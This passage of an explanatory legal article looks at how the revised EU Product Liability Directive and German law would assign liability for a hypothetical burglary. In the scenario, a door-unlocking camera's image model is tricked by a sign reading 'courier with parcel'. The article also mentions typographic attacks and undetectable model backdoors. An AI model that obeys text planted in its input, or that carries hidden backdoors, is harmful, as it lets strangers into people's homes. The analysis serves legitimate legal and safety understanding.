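That count leaves out Germany, which has also finished. A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany's Act appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. The Dutch government sent a bill to parliament in February, and both chambers have to pass it, according to Rijksoverheid's *Meer bescherming en rechtszekerheid bij schade door gebrekkige producten* (2026). Ireland's responsible department expected to meet the deadline but had not published a draft as of 4 December, according to Matheson.

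A country's delay in writing the directive into national law matters because people generally can't rely on a directive itself in a claim against a private company. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, but a household in a country that is late could still have a weaker claim than one in Germany.

Outside the EU, the UK's Law Commission proposed in October 2026 to treat software and AI systems as products too. According to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), the Commission's final report is expected in late 2027, and the government will then decide whether to legislate.

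### A burglary in Germany

Suppose a German household buys a door-unlocking camera that the manufacturer first supplied in 2028. A stranger holds up a sign reading "courier with parcel", the model outputs "courier", and the door opens. The stranger smashes a cabinet worth €900 and steals a laptop worth €1,200.

The first difficulty is that the Directive may not cover the stolen laptop. It covers injury, damage to or destruction of property, and destruction or corruption of private data. It doesn't list theft, and the laptop may be undamaged. The household could reasonably argue from the purpose of the rules that an owner who never gets a laptop back is no better off than one whose laptop burned, but the wording favours the manufacturer. Unless a court accepts the broader reading, the product-liability claim for the laptop fails whichever company the household sues.

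Compensation may also cover other losses from the same burglary. If the thief wipes the laptop, the family can claim the cost of recovering photographs it had not backed up. A resident who develops a medically recognised psychological condition as a result can claim for personal injury.

The household could sue for negligence over the laptop itself. German negligence law protects ownership more broadly and can cover theft, but the claim depends on fault. The EU had planned a separate law to make fault-based claims over AI easier. Micallef Grimaud (2026) reports in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* that the European Commission withdrew the proposal in the second half of 2025.

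### The claim against the manufacturer

The damage to the cabinet is ordinary property damage, so the household can sue the manufacturer for the €900. It has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. Once it has made the claim plausible, for example with the footage and the lock's record, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence such as test reports. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the camera is defective.

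German courts can also order disclosure from companies and authorities that aren't parties to the case. A&O Shearman gives suppliers, software providers and market surveillance authorities as examples. The household could therefore ask for PartCo's test results, or for an SBOM that an authority has collected. PartCo may refuse to reveal its own trade secrets, and its refusal doesn't create a presumption against the manufacturer.

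Several other presumptions could help the household:

- The camera breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, which could include a duty under the Cyber Resilience Act.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction in normal use. The European Union gives the example of an exploding glass bottle.
- Proof is excessively difficult because of technical complexity, and the household shows that a defect is likely.

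The last presumption suits AI models best. The European Union names machine learning as a source of complexity and says claimants don't have to explain how an AI system works to show that they face excessive difficulties. Finland and Sweden have dropped the word "excessive" from their national versions, according to Eversheds Sutherland. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The European Union says that a court can find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective, so once one household has proved its case, the next may have less to prove. A matching hash would be good evidence that two cameras contain the same model, but courts have not yet decided whether cameras with the same casing and different model weights belong to one series.

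### Whether the thief breaks the chain

Article 13 largely prevents the manufacturer from avoiding liability by arguing that the thief, not the camera, caused the loss. If a defect and another person's act together cause the damage, the company's liability stays the same. The European Union gives the example of someone exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability.

The article applies only if the defect counts as a cause, and a court could in theory decide that the thief alone caused the burglary. That would be a strange conclusion about a product that controls a front door and is meant to keep strangers out. The manufacturer would have a better argument if the resident had confirmed the visit without looking at the picture or had ignored a security update, because a claimant's own fault can reduce the compensation.

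Its remaining defence is that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. This would probably fail for the sign, because researchers at OpenAI showed in 2021 that one of their image models mistook an apple for an iPod when the apple had a paper label reading "iPod".

The defence is stronger for a hidden backdoor, since Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test. But a court would also ask whether other evidence, such as a signed training record, could have revealed the tampering. Countries may abolish the defence for particular kinds of product.

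### From the manufacturer to PartCo and ModelCo

The household can also sue PartCo, as the maker of a defective component. If both companies are liable, it can claim the full €900 from either. PartCo's disclaimers don't affect this claim, because no contract can limit liability towards the injured person.

PartCo has a defence that the manufacturer lacks. A component maker isn't liable if the defect results from the finished product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. PartCo can argue that the mistake was connecting the model to a lock. That argument should succeed if PartCo sold PorchWords for writing alerts. It would probably fail if PartCo had advertised the model for opening doors, or if the model was faulty at the task PartCo sold it for, such as by mistaking orange jackets for uniforms.

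PartCo changed PictureWords very little, but it is still responsible as a manufacturer because it sells the result under its own name. Computer Weekly's *Produkthaftung und KI* adds that under the German rules, training an AI on one's own data could be a substantial modification, which also makes a company liable as the manufacturer. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the fine-tuning was thousands of times too small to make PartCo the provider of the modified model.

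A manufacturer that pays the household can try to recover the money from PartCo, but only if PartCo is also liable. National law determines whether the cap in the supply agreement applies between the two companies. The Directive also lets an integrator waive, by contract, its right of recourse against a small software maker. In the EU, a small company is one with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. If PartCo is that small and its contract includes such a waiver, the manufacturer bears the loss.

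The claim is least likely to reach ModelCo. If volunteers developed PictureWords and released it as free and open-source software outside any business, the Directive doesn't apply to them. According to the European Union, a manufacturer that builds such software into a commercial product can still be liable for its defects.

A company that gives PictureWords away to attract customers to its paid services is in a less certain position, because supplying something free can still be a commercial activity and courts haven't settled when this applies to open weights. The company could also use PartCo's defence about the camera's design, or show that its original file didn't have the defect. Anyone can check for the defect by showing the same sign to both versions of the model, and the original would probably fail as well. If fine-tuning had introduced the fault, the claim would reach PartCo but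 not the company that released PictureWords.

### Who should bear the loss

In the burglary, the manufacturer will probably pay for the cabinet and recover little or nothing. The best argument for this result is that the manufacturer chose how to use the model. ModelCo published a model that describes pictures, and only the manufacturer knew that a description would open a door. Even without understanding the model, the manufacturer could have prevented the burglary by requiring a delivery code. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should generally place a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, which here seems to be the manufacturer.

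The argument for making the developer responsible is that one correction at the source could protect every product. Suppose 50 camera makers use PictureWords, and each would have to spend €20,000 on an extra check, for a total of €1 million. If ModelCo could instead spend €200,000 to train the model to ignore signs, society would save €800,000, but ModelCo has little reason to do so while others pay for the burglaries. The developer also knows how it trained the model, and with a hosted model, only the supplier can change the weights or keep them the same.

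The comparison assumes that retraining would work and would harm nobody else. An app that describes the surroundings to blind people needs a model that reads signs, so removing that ability would make PictureWords worse for blind users. A manufacturer with the weights could also have tested the model in the finished camera, and only those tests include the lock.

The manufacturer should bear the loss from the sign attack unless PartCo knew about the orange jackets and kept quiet, or replaced, without notice, a hosted model that the manufacturer had tested. In those cases PartCo could have prevented the harm with an email, and it should reimburse the manufacturer in full. A liability cap of 12 months' fees weakens PartCo's incentive to send that email, so manufacturers should try to exclude undisclosed faults and unannounced changes from the cap.

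Some losses can't be prevented at a reasonable cost, but the manufacturer is usually well placed to spread them across its customers. If a million cameras led to 100 burglaries a year at €2,100 each, the annual loss would be €210,000, or 21 cents per camera. A start-up with 2,000 cameras has too few customers to spread a large loss, and one serious injury could bankrupt it. If the liable company is insolvent, the Directive allows but doesn't require countries to compensate victims through special schemes, preferably without public money.
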